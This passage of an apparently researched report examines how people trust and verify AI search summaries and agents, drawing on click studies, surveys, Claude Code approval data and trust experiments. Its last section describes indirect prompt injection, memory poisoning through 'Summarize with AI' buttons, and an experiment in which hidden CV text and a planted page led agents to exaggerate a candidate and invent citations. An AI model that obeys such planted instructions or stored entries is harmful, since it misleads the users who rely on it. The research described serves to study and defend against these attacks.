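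| Other searches: clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other searches: share with no click | 50% | 47% |

In a revised version, Agarwal and Sen estimated that a summary reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. They found no change in clicks on adverts or in how often people searched.

Random assignment matters here because Google shows summaries more often for questions, and many questions, such as how old an actor is, need no click with or without a summary. The kind of search could therefore entirely explain why people click less on pages with summaries. With random assignment, both groups should have searched for things like actors' ages about equally often. The lower half of the table supports this, since the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate on searches where the extension had nothing to hide.

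A study without random assignment would have compared the two kinds of search within the table's left-hand column and found 0.25 fewer clicks on pages with a summary. The experiment's estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.24. For searches without a click, the simpler comparison gives a gap of 22 percentage points instead of 18. The kind of search therefore made little difference, which makes older records that lack random assignment somewhat more believable.

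Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times with the summary and 0.60 times without it. Summaries further down made no difference to clicks. Google also chooses the position, so it may have put summaries lower down on searches where people would have clicked anyway.

### What a missing click means

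Every time a reader doesn't click through from a summary, the publisher loses a visitor, but the missing click is much weaker evidence about trust. For example, someone who wants a shop's opening hours and reads the right ones in the summary has no reason to visit the shop's website.

It is also a mistake to count the lost clicks as failures to check a summary, because people in the group without summaries had none to check and clicked to get an answer. The difference between the groups instead measures how often a summary replaces a visit to a website.

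In the left-hand column, people who saw a summary opened no other website from that page in 72% of searches, so they checked at most 28% of the summaries by opening another site. The true share must be lower, since some people clicked to buy something or to read further. People could also have checked in ways that a count of clicks would not record, such as comparing the summary with the short extracts under the ordinary results.

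Click records can't show whether that is too little checking, because they don't include what was at stake or how many of the summaries were wrong. Researchers could identify errors by saving each summary and comparing it with its sources, as Xu and colleagues did in their audit. They could then test whether people clicked more often when the summary was wrong. In the laboratory, Yazan and colleagues found that people did not.

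After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good its information was and how easily they found things. People with and without summaries gave almost identical ratings. More than 95% of each group either hadn't noticed a change to their search pages or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the experience of searching.

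That is a fair description of the ratings, but they are a coarse measure. Most searches in both groups had no summary, and a person who saves ten seconds on some of the others may not remember it two weeks later. The ratings also don't measure whether people found the right answer. Still, they make it seem unlikely that people read the summaries out of strong trust, because people who trusted and valued them that much should have noticed when they were gone. A simpler explanation is that people read whatever is at the top of the page and stop when it seems to answer the question.

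### How rarely people open a cited source

The best-known figure on how often people click cited sources comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covers 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

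Pew's researchers inferred clicks from a list of the web addresses each person visited. They ran the same searches again in April to see which links came up, and if the next address the person visited after a search matched one of those links, they counted it as a click. This method misses clicks on sources that had dropped out of the summary by April and on any source after the first three. But it credits the summary with clicks on links that also appeared in the ordinary results. The 1% is therefore rough, though errors like these would have to be very large to hide a widespread habit of opening sources.

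Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks in the newer experiment. If "all clicks" means clicks on pages with a summary, people clicked a summary link about three times per hundred such pages, which is more than Pew found but still very few.

The two studies differ much more on clicking in general. Pew recorded a click in about 9% of visits to pages with a summary, while 28% of such searches in the experiment led to at least one click. The extension recorded every click directly, while Pew looked only at the next page a person opened. Agarwal and Sen also left out people who rarely browsed. The relative drop in clicking is far more consistent, at 47% in Pew's records and about 40% in the experiment, so it is safer to rely on than either study's absolute level.

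People who clicked through stayed on the website about as long, and were just as likely to leave immediately, whether or not they had seen a summary. So there is no sign that those who still click after seeing a summary are more careful readers.

The experiment also recorded clicks in AI Mode, which is close to a chatbot. Participants opened 0.36 websites per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search for people using Google as usual, and 70% of conversations led to no clicks. Agarwal and Sen counted all the clicks in a conversation together, even if the person asked several questions, so the comparison if anything overstates how often people click in AI Mode.

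These participants clicked less even though they rated the quality of the information, and searching as a whole, well below the other two groups. Many in the group had removed the extension or installed another one to get around it, so the ratings come only from people who tolerated AI Mode. These dropouts make the comparison unreliable as a measure of cause and effect.

### What people say about trust and clicking

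In its 2026 survey of news audiences, the Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use AI chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 20% of all respondents trust news from chatbots. Trust is higher among people who use chatbots for news, at 44%, than among non-users, at 17%, and the overall figure is low because most respondents are non-users. More than half of the users still get news from a source they don't say they trust, although some of them may have no firm view.

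Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of the survey's respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, not of chatbot users, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Among those who do, between 37% and 53% say they always or often click through, depending on how the two figures were rounded.

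The question also measured clicking rather than checking. The most common reason people gave for clicking through from a chatbot was wanting more detail (51%). Chatbot users were more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about the source. But a third of them also ask the chatbot itself to judge how reliable a news source is. That may be useful, but it means they rely on the chatbot for both the news and the assessment of news sources.

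The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries about the AI answers in search results. A third said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

That survey result is very hard to reconcile with Pew's 1%. If a third of people opened a source for only half of the summaries they saw, nobody else ever opened one, and everyone saw the same number of summaries, people would still click in about 17% of cases. Adding Pew's clicks on ordinary results raises the recorded figure only to 9%. The survey and the records cover different people, and mostly different countries, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

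The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember what they do, or give the answer that sounds responsible. A more charitable explanation is that people mainly remember the searches that mattered to them. A person who opened four sources before choosing a mortgage will remember doing so, but may forget the two hundred summaries she read about actors and opening hours. She would be wrong about how often she clicks but right that she checks when it matters. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record people's browsing and also ask them about their checking and what was at stake.

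*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a study by the accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they rely on AI output without verifying it. It also cites a survey by EY, another accountancy firm, in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify what AI writes. These are self-reports too, but people who want to look responsible would overstate how often they check, so the problem would seem smaller than it is.

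### Doubt that changes little

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI summaries led even less trusting people to open fewer websites. Participants rated their trust in AI-generated information before the experiment started. Summaries reduced clicks by 0.27 per search among people who rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, and by 0.19 among everyone else. Stated trust may matter somewhat, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Comfort with using AI tools made a clearer difference, with 0.28 fewer clicks per search among people who were comfortable and 0.15 fewer among the rest.

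Interviews help explain why people who doubt AI answers still use them heavily. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes Northwestern University researchers' interviews with 20 people who get news through AI. All 20 preferred to ask an AI system rather than go directly to a news publisher. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said they "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" but find the convenience worth it for most of what they do. In a separate set of 53 interviews, people liked tailoring the information to their interests and saw chatbots as adding to journalism rather than replacing it. Both groups are far too small to represent news readers in general.

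Some of the Northwestern interviewees said they use AI to get a basic understanding of a story and go to a newspaper when a lot is at stake. This is a sensible policy, but they have to recognise when a lot is at stake, including when a quick question has turned into a serious one.

Some of the interviewees judged answers by looking through the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without opening them. Hagar reported their reasoning as "I can trust CNN, so therefore I can trust" the AI's answer. This doesn't follow, because CNN's reputation is a reason to believe what CNN published, and a reader who doesn't open the link has seen only an AI system's sentence with CNN's name beside it. The shortcut can flag an answer that rests on an unknown blog but not one that misreports CNN, and Onweller and colleagues found that the linked page often doesn't support the claim.

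The interviews also suggest why citations raised trust in the laboratory even though few people looked at them. A familiar outlet's name can reassure readers, so they may feel less need to open links to more respected outlets.

Ryser and colleagues collected written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Only six expressed unrestricted trust in language models. About half of those who used the models said that "hallucinations", meaning plausible but false statements, had not changed their trust in the models. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered the figure to 70–80% for answers that have to be correct. Higher stakes are a reason to check more rather than to think the system less accurate, and the respondent may have meant only that they would check more.

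More than half of the people who had come across hallucinations recognised them by the poor quality of the content. That is worrying, because a false statement in a well-written summary lacks that sign. One respondent learned about hallucinations from the survey and was alarmed, having "had a lot of texts summarized". Another felt fairly safe because they used the model only to shorten or rearrange their own texts. Authors do have an advantage, since they know what the original said and can see what is missing.

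### Where people would draw the line

In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, each respondent judged nine imagined tasks for an AI agent, one from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than those involving physical health, mental health or their profession. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more or expected it to save them money, and less if they feared losing the satisfaction of doing something themselves. Worries about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

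Google answered nearly all of the health questions in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues with an AI summary. Someone who would never ask an agent to interpret her symptoms may still type them into a search box, and the first thing she reads will probably be an AI system's account of what they mean. Google made that choice for her without her changing her mind about delegating her health, so her stated preference is a poor guide to whether she will read AI summaries about it.

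Respondents were also more willing to delegate a task if they had already used AI for it. Using it may have reassured them, or people who were already willing may have been the first to try it. Wheeler and colleagues questioned each person only once, so we can't tell from their data whether the use or the willingness came first.

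## Studies of how trust changes with experience

People who have read AI summaries for a year may have stopped looking for mistakes, or they may have learned where to look. The same person could do both, for example by no longer checking names and dates but always opening the source when a summary mentions a deadline. Researchers have to compare people with different amounts of experience to find out which is more common. The largest records for such comparisons come from programmers.

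### Programmers who approve less and interrupt more

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its use in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, the agent by default asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

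Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work done between a user's message and the point where the agent next stops.

Anthropic suggests that automatic approval rises because people find a better way to supervise, though the rise looks like complacency. New users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

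The shift toward automatic approval probably can't explain all the extra interruptions. If people had interrupted each kind of session at a constant rate and only the mix of sessions had changed, they would have to interrupt about 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% of other turns to produce the increase. A gap that large seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more, though perhaps because they take on harder tasks. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

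The comparison also has a selection problem. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Giving up manual approval matters less if people were approving carelessly anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of these actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the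 command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so the check was already poor before repetition made it worse. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also used these results to justify a new default, in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval, so new users no longer face the choice that the earlier figures describe.

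Users were much more demanding about Claude Code's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Some probably changed their minds about what they wanted, but a plan is also easier to judge than the fiftieth command. People seem to become careless about repetitive approvals, so it could be sensible to approve fewer commands individually and check plans and results more closely. We can't tell from a count of interruptions whether experienced users do this, because the count doesn't record whether they interrupt when the agent is going wrong.

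### Why code is a poor guide to summaries

A programmer can watch the agent work, run the finished program and see whether it does what she asked. If she approved a bad change, a test may later fail, and she learns to watch for that kind of change. Many errors in code become apparent, though some, such as security holes, stay hidden for years.

A summary arrives complete within seconds, so the reader has no chance to interrupt the system while it works. No error appears if the summary leaves something out, so by her 750th summary she may know the system's style well without having learned anything about its omissions. She also gets less practice than a programmer. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a later report from Anthropic.

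Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check, and suggests that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as law and medicine, where verifying an agent's work takes more effort. But if that effort means people rarely find errors, their trust could instead grow faster than programmers' trust does, and with less justification.

### Trust over half an hour and over several years

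*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) measured trust repeatedly within a single session. Its 302 participants had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model and how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone.

Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn (one exchange with the model), while confidence fell by 0.115. People took fewer than five turns on average, so the average total change was about half a point. Trust stayed stable for 76.5% of participants and rose by two points or more for 15.6%. Those whose trust rose had started at an average of 4.0, compared with almost 6 for the stable group, who had little room to go higher. The average increase therefore mostly reflects people who began with less trust coming to trust the model more.

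If reliance depends on both trust in the system and self-confidence, as Lee and See argue, both changes should make people rely on the system more. Participants' behaviour partly fits this prediction. People whose confidence dropped asked the model to edit their text more often than people whose confidence held steady. Those who lost confidence and then regained it asked for feedback more often than those who didn't recover. The study can't show whether the requests changed people's confidence or their confidence changed what they requested. It also can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake, because it didn't test whether participants could tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones.

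*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with logistics experts about their AI planning system, which some had used since its introduction years earlier. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its flaws. This is the best evidence here that familiarity can improve people's judgement of a system as well as increase their trust in it, but it relies on the experts' own accounts of how their trust developed.

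Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust by making the system harder for the experts to understand and control. Something similar could happen to readers of AI summaries without their noticing. When Google moved its search summaries from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, anything readers had learned about the old model's weaknesses may have stopped being useful.

The experts also overrode some of the system's correct decisions in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. These overrides would count as under-reliance by a strict measure, which doesn't take well-being into account.

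### Errors that people see

Experience can also reduce trust, at least when people notice a mistake. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found in two experiments with a predictive algorithm that a serious early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. Readers may therefore be more likely to give up on an AI summarizer if they catch a bad summary in their first week than if they catch one after a year. But the timing stopped mattering when people had more control over how to use the predictions. Readers usually have a lot of control, since they can use one sentence of a summary and ignore the rest, so timing may matter less for them.

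Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice, and trust fell after both early and late errors. Trust may be harder to regain after a long run of bad advice than after one mistake. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German university research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment in which participants' trust fell as an AI's advice got worse and did not return to its original level when the advice improved.

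People notice errors but don't necessarily adjust to them by the right amount. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The last column of the table shows what the chance of winning that reward would be worth if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

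| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The value falls by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but the bids fall by only 6. People undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one. This may be partly because they had to write the instructions for the new diagram themselves and doubted they could. But if they expected to write adequate instructions 60% of the time, their bids should have been 27, 21 and 15 cents, a drop of 12 cents, which is still twice what Anthis and colleagues found. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so it was reasonable for people to keep some of their earlier opinion of AI.

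These participants had what Lee and See call poor resolution, even though the researchers showed them every failure and then told them the failure rate. That is far better information than a reader of summaries gets.

When nobody points out an AI's errors, people may become more compliant as they keep using it. Zhang's doctoral thesis on AI decision support found that people were especially likely to over-rely on recommendations when decisions were difficult and after repeated interactions with the AI.

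### Practice with AI and skill without it

After months of delegating reading to AI, even a reader who wants to check its summaries may find it harder to do so. Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for a similar loss of skill over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). In each of three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the truth, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

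Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But on the new items that followed, people were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. The drop came almost entirely from failing to recognise fake news, while accuracy on real news stayed about the same. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's long-term ability to detect misinformation.

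Their data support a weaker conclusion. The judgements people made at the start of each session, before any help, are a better measure of lasting skill. Accuracy on these was 6.8 points lower in week 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger drop came at the end of a session of about 40 minutes, when, as Rani and colleagues recognise, people may have been tired or still expecting the chatbot to do the work. The two drops are 8.5 points apart, but by a rough calculation chance alone could produce a gap of about 12, so they may not differ.

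The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom could explain some of the decline. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, which made deferring to it a good policy. After four weeks of correct answers from the chatbot, people had not learned to find the answers themselves, but the experiment doesn't show that they lost a skill they had.

Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer unaided after using AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes research that tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they engaged with it. A law student might also improve if she reads a lease before comparing her notes with an AI summary,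 but she gets no practice if she reads only the summary.

### Dependence and wrong medical instructions

*Learned dependence* is a habit of relying on AI that grows with repeated use, often at the expense of independent thinking. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, tested whether people who have this habit more strongly are worse at recognising errors. In a setup unusually close to reading a summary with the source open, 338 students saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o. Some students got an accurate version, and others got one in which the researchers had changed critical medical details in three places.

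Students trusted the accurate versions more than the inaccurate ones, but this gap was smaller among students who said they depended more on AI. With each additional point on a five-point dependence scale, the gap shrank by about 0.4 points on a five-point trust scale.

A second experiment, with 563 online workers and six altered details, found a similar pattern. Even people of average dependence trusted the accurate version only 0.2 points more than the wrong one, although they had the original text beside it. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference disappears for people just under half a point above average in dependence. However, two of the four trust questions were about AI tools in general, which probably made the scale less sensitive to errors in the text.

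Neither experiment shows that using AI made people dependent or less careful. Ahmed and colleagues measured dependence with a questionnaire, so it may be that people who dislike checking take up AI most eagerly. In the first experiment, the questions about dependence and trust also overlapped so much that they may have partly measured the same thing. Rushing could also explain the results. The online workers earned 50 cents, and someone who agreed with most statements and skimmed the text would score high on dependence and miss the errors. Very few people gave the same answer throughout, but that rules out only the most obvious kind of rushing. To show that heavy use causes dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to months of heavy or light use.

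### How the stakes could rise

Growing use of AI is most dangerous if people hand over more important tasks while also checking less, becoming worse at checking, and never learning about the errors they missed. The invented example of a reader's first and second thousand summaries combined most of these changes, but the evidence for each is uneven.

| Change as use grows | What researchers have measured | What is still an inference for summaries |
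|---|---|---|
| More important tasks | Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months | Readers move from news stories to contracts |
| Fewer checks | Experienced programmers use automatic approval more, and testers refuse fewer dangerous commands late in a session | Readers open fewer sources as the months pass |
| Fading skill | People recognise less fake news just after AI help | Readers lose the ability to work through a long document |
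| No feedback | People trust a system less after errors they notice | Errors that readers miss leave their trust intact |

The evidence in the first row is particularly indirect. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat, but the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Longer tasks also aren't necessarily more important.

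The inference in the last row is the safest of the four, because people are unlikely to lose trust over an error they never discover. It also matters most for summaries, because a reader who never opens the source doesn't see the text that could reveal an error, whereas people in the 1993 flight simulation had gauges to check but overlooked them.

No published study appears to have followed readers of AI summaries for months and recorded whether they check the summaries less over time. Agarwal and Sen's browsing records cover only two weeks. According to de Jong, most research on AI-assisted decisions covers single sessions, and the few studies of repeated use measure trust and reliance rather than whether people keep their ability to reason without AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

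A useful study would follow new users for about a year, save every summary they read along with its sources, and record which sources they open. Researchers could then see whether people check less often across the board, or only where the summaries are reliable and little is at stake. Testing the same people at the start and end, alongside a group without summaries, would show whether they could still find the important clause in an unfamiliar document themselves.

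## Tests and cases of manipulated summaries

Most errors that auditors find in AI summaries are accidents. But a company, campaigner or criminal may want a particular summary to be wrong, and can sometimes make it so by changing something the AI system reads, without access to the system itself.

### How an outsider can change a summary

The best-known way to manipulate an AI summary is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or document so that an AI system reading it follows them. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only report. A person looking at the same page may not see the instructions.

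An outsider can also influence a summary without giving the AI system instructions, by publishing slanted pages in the hope that the system will use them as sources. If the system summarises these pages faithfully, a reader who follows the citations will find that they support every sentence. Marketers call the general practice of writing for AI systems *generative engine optimisation*.

The third route is memory. Many assistants store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. If an outsider adds an entry, it can affect answers for weeks after the user closes the page it came from.

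Average error rates from audits are a poor guide to the risk of manipulated summaries, because an attacker can choose where the errors fall. Suppose 10,000 tenants ask an AI about a landlord's standard lease, and 2% get a wrong answer by accident. The 200 mistakes will probably concern different clauses, and some will favour the tenants. A landlord who hid an instruction in the lease could make the AI misstate the exit fee in the landlord's favour, and this might affect any tenant who uploads the lease. An attacker can also target questions where a wrong answer does serious harm and readers rarely check.

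People may also be less on guard against these attacks. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares them with phishing, in which a stranger sends a deceptive message. Someone who gets an unexpected email may wonder whether it is safe, but someone who has given an agent a job mainly wants to know whether the job is done.

### Buttons that tell an assistant what to remember

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to insert instructions into AI assistants' memories. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines a request to summarize the page with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

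Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Several promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Free tools for making the buttons probably helped the practice spread.

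A reader who clicks such a button may well get an accurate summary. Checking it against the page may reveal nothing wrong, because any harm comes weeks later, when she asks the assistant which product to buy. The memory entry could also do more than the company intended. Microsoft points out that some of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers write there.

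Microsoft observed attempts at manipulation but did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the entry, whether later answers changed, or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

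The figures also can't show how common the practice is, because they leave out buttons whose links nobody emailed and there is no count of harmless links to compare them with. They do show that dozens of companies thought it was worth trying.

### Nine jobs with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues tested whether people notice a manipulated agent by building simulated workplaces and recruiting 303 people online. About nine in ten had a university degree, and half used language models every day. Each person did three of nine tasks with an agent's help in a session of about 40 minutes. The tasks were writing cover letters, choosing a job applicant, writing a medical report, assessing code, answering a question from the web, adding a software package, booking appointments and travel, handling email, and comparing transport prices.

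The researchers set up an attack in every task. In the hiring task, hidden text in one applicant's CV led the agent to exaggerate his qualifications. In the medical task, the agent reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. In the web task, a planted page made the agent stop searching and invent its citations.

For each job, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. They counted as having identified the attack only if they also described how it worked. Participants saw one of three kinds of warning, chosen at random.

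| Warning | Noticed something | IT professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Li and colleagues stress that 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong and 2.7% identified the attack. These figures apparently come from the group that saw only the opening notice, and they are probably shares of jobs rather than participants. Across all three groups, the rate of noticing was 14.1%, but Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. Both figures can be correct if many people noticed only one attack out of three.

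Even so, people missed most of the attacks, including some they could have caught without technical knowledge. Participants rated the medical attack as the most serious of the nine but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. The depression score in that attack is the sum of nine answers, so anyone who opened the questionnaire could have added it up.

Before starting, about three-quarters of participants said they often checked AI output, and about as many were at least fairly confident that they could spot problems with it. Neither answer predicted who noticed an attack. People who said they often checked noticed 8.26% of the time, and those who said they checked less often noticed 8.22%. One student gave a possible reason: "I only checked the first few things." After those matched, the student trusted the agent.

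Of the people who trusted the agent little during a job, 23% noticed, compared with 7% of those who trusted it more. But they answered both questions in the same questionnaire after the job, so, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, noticing may have caused the distrust rather than resulted from it.

### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues describe an "Expert's Paradox", in which professionals judge the quality of an agent's work but take for granted how the agent produced it. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the IT professionals who saw only the opening notice detected anything wrong, compared with 8.1% of other participants. The professionals also did worse at assessing code, at 9.1% against 13.5%.

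This is weaker evidence than the name suggests. IT professionals noticed less than other participants in all three rows of the table, but each gap is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also steered the coding jobs towards people with relevant backgrounds, so some of the other participants may have been experienced programmers too. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave people no visible protection.

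The result for education is statistically firmer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for everyone else. The more educated group may have noticed less often because they were more absorbed in the task, though the study didn't test this.

### Warnings and practice

The opening notice did little, and only 24% of the people who got it confirmed seeing it. Reminders and alerts worked better, although the difference between them could be due to chance. The group sizes are also unclear, because Li and colleagues report nearly equal groups of about 100 in one place but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results.

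Interruptions seemed to help most when a check was easy. When an alert replaced the opening notice, the share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web search. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for comparing transport prices and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The formula for checking would predict this, because a warning doesn't shorten a long check. But the percentages are consistent with groups of about 20 people per job, so 15% probably means three people.

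The alert also never interrupted anyone needlessly, because it appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and every job contained an attack. It would lack this advantage in ordinary use, where a system would first have to recognise the attack. A system that could do that reliably could simply block the attack.

Participants who missed the attacks but saw reminders or alerts often said that their trust in AI had risen. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A warning that readers don't act on may therefore be worse than no warning, if it leads them to think the system will catch attacks for them.

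Li and colleagues recommend practice with simulated attacks. Over 90% of the people who had noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. However, these were the participants who had done best, and they were only reporting what they intended to do. Nobody tested participants again a month later to see whether they noticed more attacks or had also started to reject good work.

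The main result is also hard to interpret because the study included no harmless jobs. Agents often produce slightly odd text, and some people might have answered "unsure" about an honest agent's work. If 5% of people would have questioned harmless work, the opening-notice group was even worse at detecting attacks than 8.6% suggests. The study also had no one do the same jobs without an agent, and a busy manager who reads twenty CVs herself might also fall for an exaggerated one.

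The participants were playing roles for €9 an hour, with no real patient or applicant depending on them, which probably made them less careful. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and the researchers chose attacks that worked on it 98.9% of the time. The study therefore measures how often people notice a successful attack, not how often attacks succeed.

### Good explanations for wrong answers

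Someone who doubts an AI system's answer might ask it to explain itself. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested what happens if an attacker controls the explanation. The 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and the explanations for both followed the same prescribed styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

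People relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, wrong answers got an average rating of 4.53 and right answers 4.59, a difference that could be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

People probably rely on an explanation when they don't know the answer, which makes the first pair of figures less surprising. Across all the ratings, right answers scored roughly 0.4 points higher than wrong ones. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand. But people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions, and also in medicine and business, where many people would want help.

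The most persuasive explanations tended to use a neutral tone and cite studies or statistics, or use equations. Flattery and sympathy usually worked less well, although in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people seemed to agree with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Microsoft advises users who see a suspicious recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. These results suggest that the reasons alone are a poor test of a recommendation, though opening the references could help.

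The two studies had conflicting results on who is most vulnerable. People with university degrees and older people were better at distrusting wrong answers in Fan and colleagues' experiment, but people with higher degrees and people over 34 noticed fewer attacks in Li and colleagues' experiment. Both results could be right, because schooling helps with exam questions, while familiarity with software may help people spot an agent's odd behaviour. Neither result supports a general claim about which people need protecting.

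Fan and colleagues also looked at how trust changed over runs of good and bad explanations. After one "detected" attack, the average rating of the next answer was 4.1, and after ten in a row it was close to 2. Over runs of good explanations, the average rose from 4.2 to more than 5.8.

These curves probably exaggerate how much people learned. An attack counted as detected if the participant rated the answer 3 or lower, so the people with ten detections in a row include any who distrust every answer. They will rate the next answer low too, without having learned anything.

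In a more direct test, three-quarters of the answers people saw were wrong, but nobody told them which ones. Whether one explanation was good or bad made practically no difference to how much they trusted the next. Trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the whole session. General trust in AI hardly changed either, with 10.1% of people going from some trust to neutral and 10.9% going from neutral to some trust.

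### How often attacks succeed

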